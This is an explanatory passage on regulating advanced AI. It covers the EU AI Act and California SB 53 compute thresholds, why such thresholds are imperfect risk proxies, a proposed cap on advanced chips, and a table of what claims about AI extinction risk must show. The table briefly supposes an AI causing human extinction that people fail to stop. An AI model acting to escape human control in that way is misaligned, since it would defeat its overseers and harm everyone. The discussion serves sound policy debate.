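The European Union's AI Act applies special rules to general-purpose models, which it defines partly by their ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. It presumes that such a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can also designate models on other grounds, such as how many people use them. The Act also classifies some AI systems by their use, such as hiring or credit scoring. California's SB 53 covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. It defines a catastrophic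 risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident.

Neither law depends on a theory of intelligence, and officials can apply both to systems that exist now. But the laws contain vague terms, such as "wide range", and neither bans superintelligence.

The amount of computing power used to train a model is easy to check, but it is an imperfect guide to danger. If training became twice as efficient every year, a model that takes 4 × 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take only 5 × 10²⁵ in three years, which would put it below California's threshold with its abilities unchanged. Casper and colleagues accept that such thresholds are poor proxies for risk, but they defend using them for process rules, such as registration. A company whose harmless model is covered by a registration law has to fill in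 some extra forms, while a ban on the same model would deprive people of a useful product.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in their book that nobody should be allowed to keep more than eight of 2024's most advanced AI chips without international monitoring. Such a law would be clear, and it would apply to objects that exist. A better form of the objection is that its supporters need to show that it would catch the dangerous projects, and that the danger justifies restricting the harmless ones. A ban that covers more activity needs more evidence to support it.

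### What each claim requires

Critics of the case for AI risk can make claims that need very different support, and so can its proponents. The table lists what each main claim requires, along with a common argument that doesn't meet that requirement.

| Claim | What its holder must show | What isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| "Near-certain extinction" | That every premise of the extinction argument is close to certain, including that people would fail to stop the AI. An overall probability of 95 per cent requires an average of nearly 99 per cent for each of the four. | That extinction is possible, or that critics can't explain intelligence |
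| "A risk worth acting on" | That a particular measure would prevent enough expected harm to justify its costs, on a defensible range of probabilities | That the harm would be enormous |
| "Impossible" | An obstacle that would stop every way of building such an AI, or of its causing extinction | That nobody knows how to build one, or that one method won't work |
| "Negligible" | Positive reasons to think that at least one premise is very improbable, or that several are improbable enough together | That it has never happened, or that nobody can define intelligence |
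| "Unproven" | A specific gap in the argument or its evidence, and a standard of proof that the holder would also apply to other risks | That some proponents argue badly |
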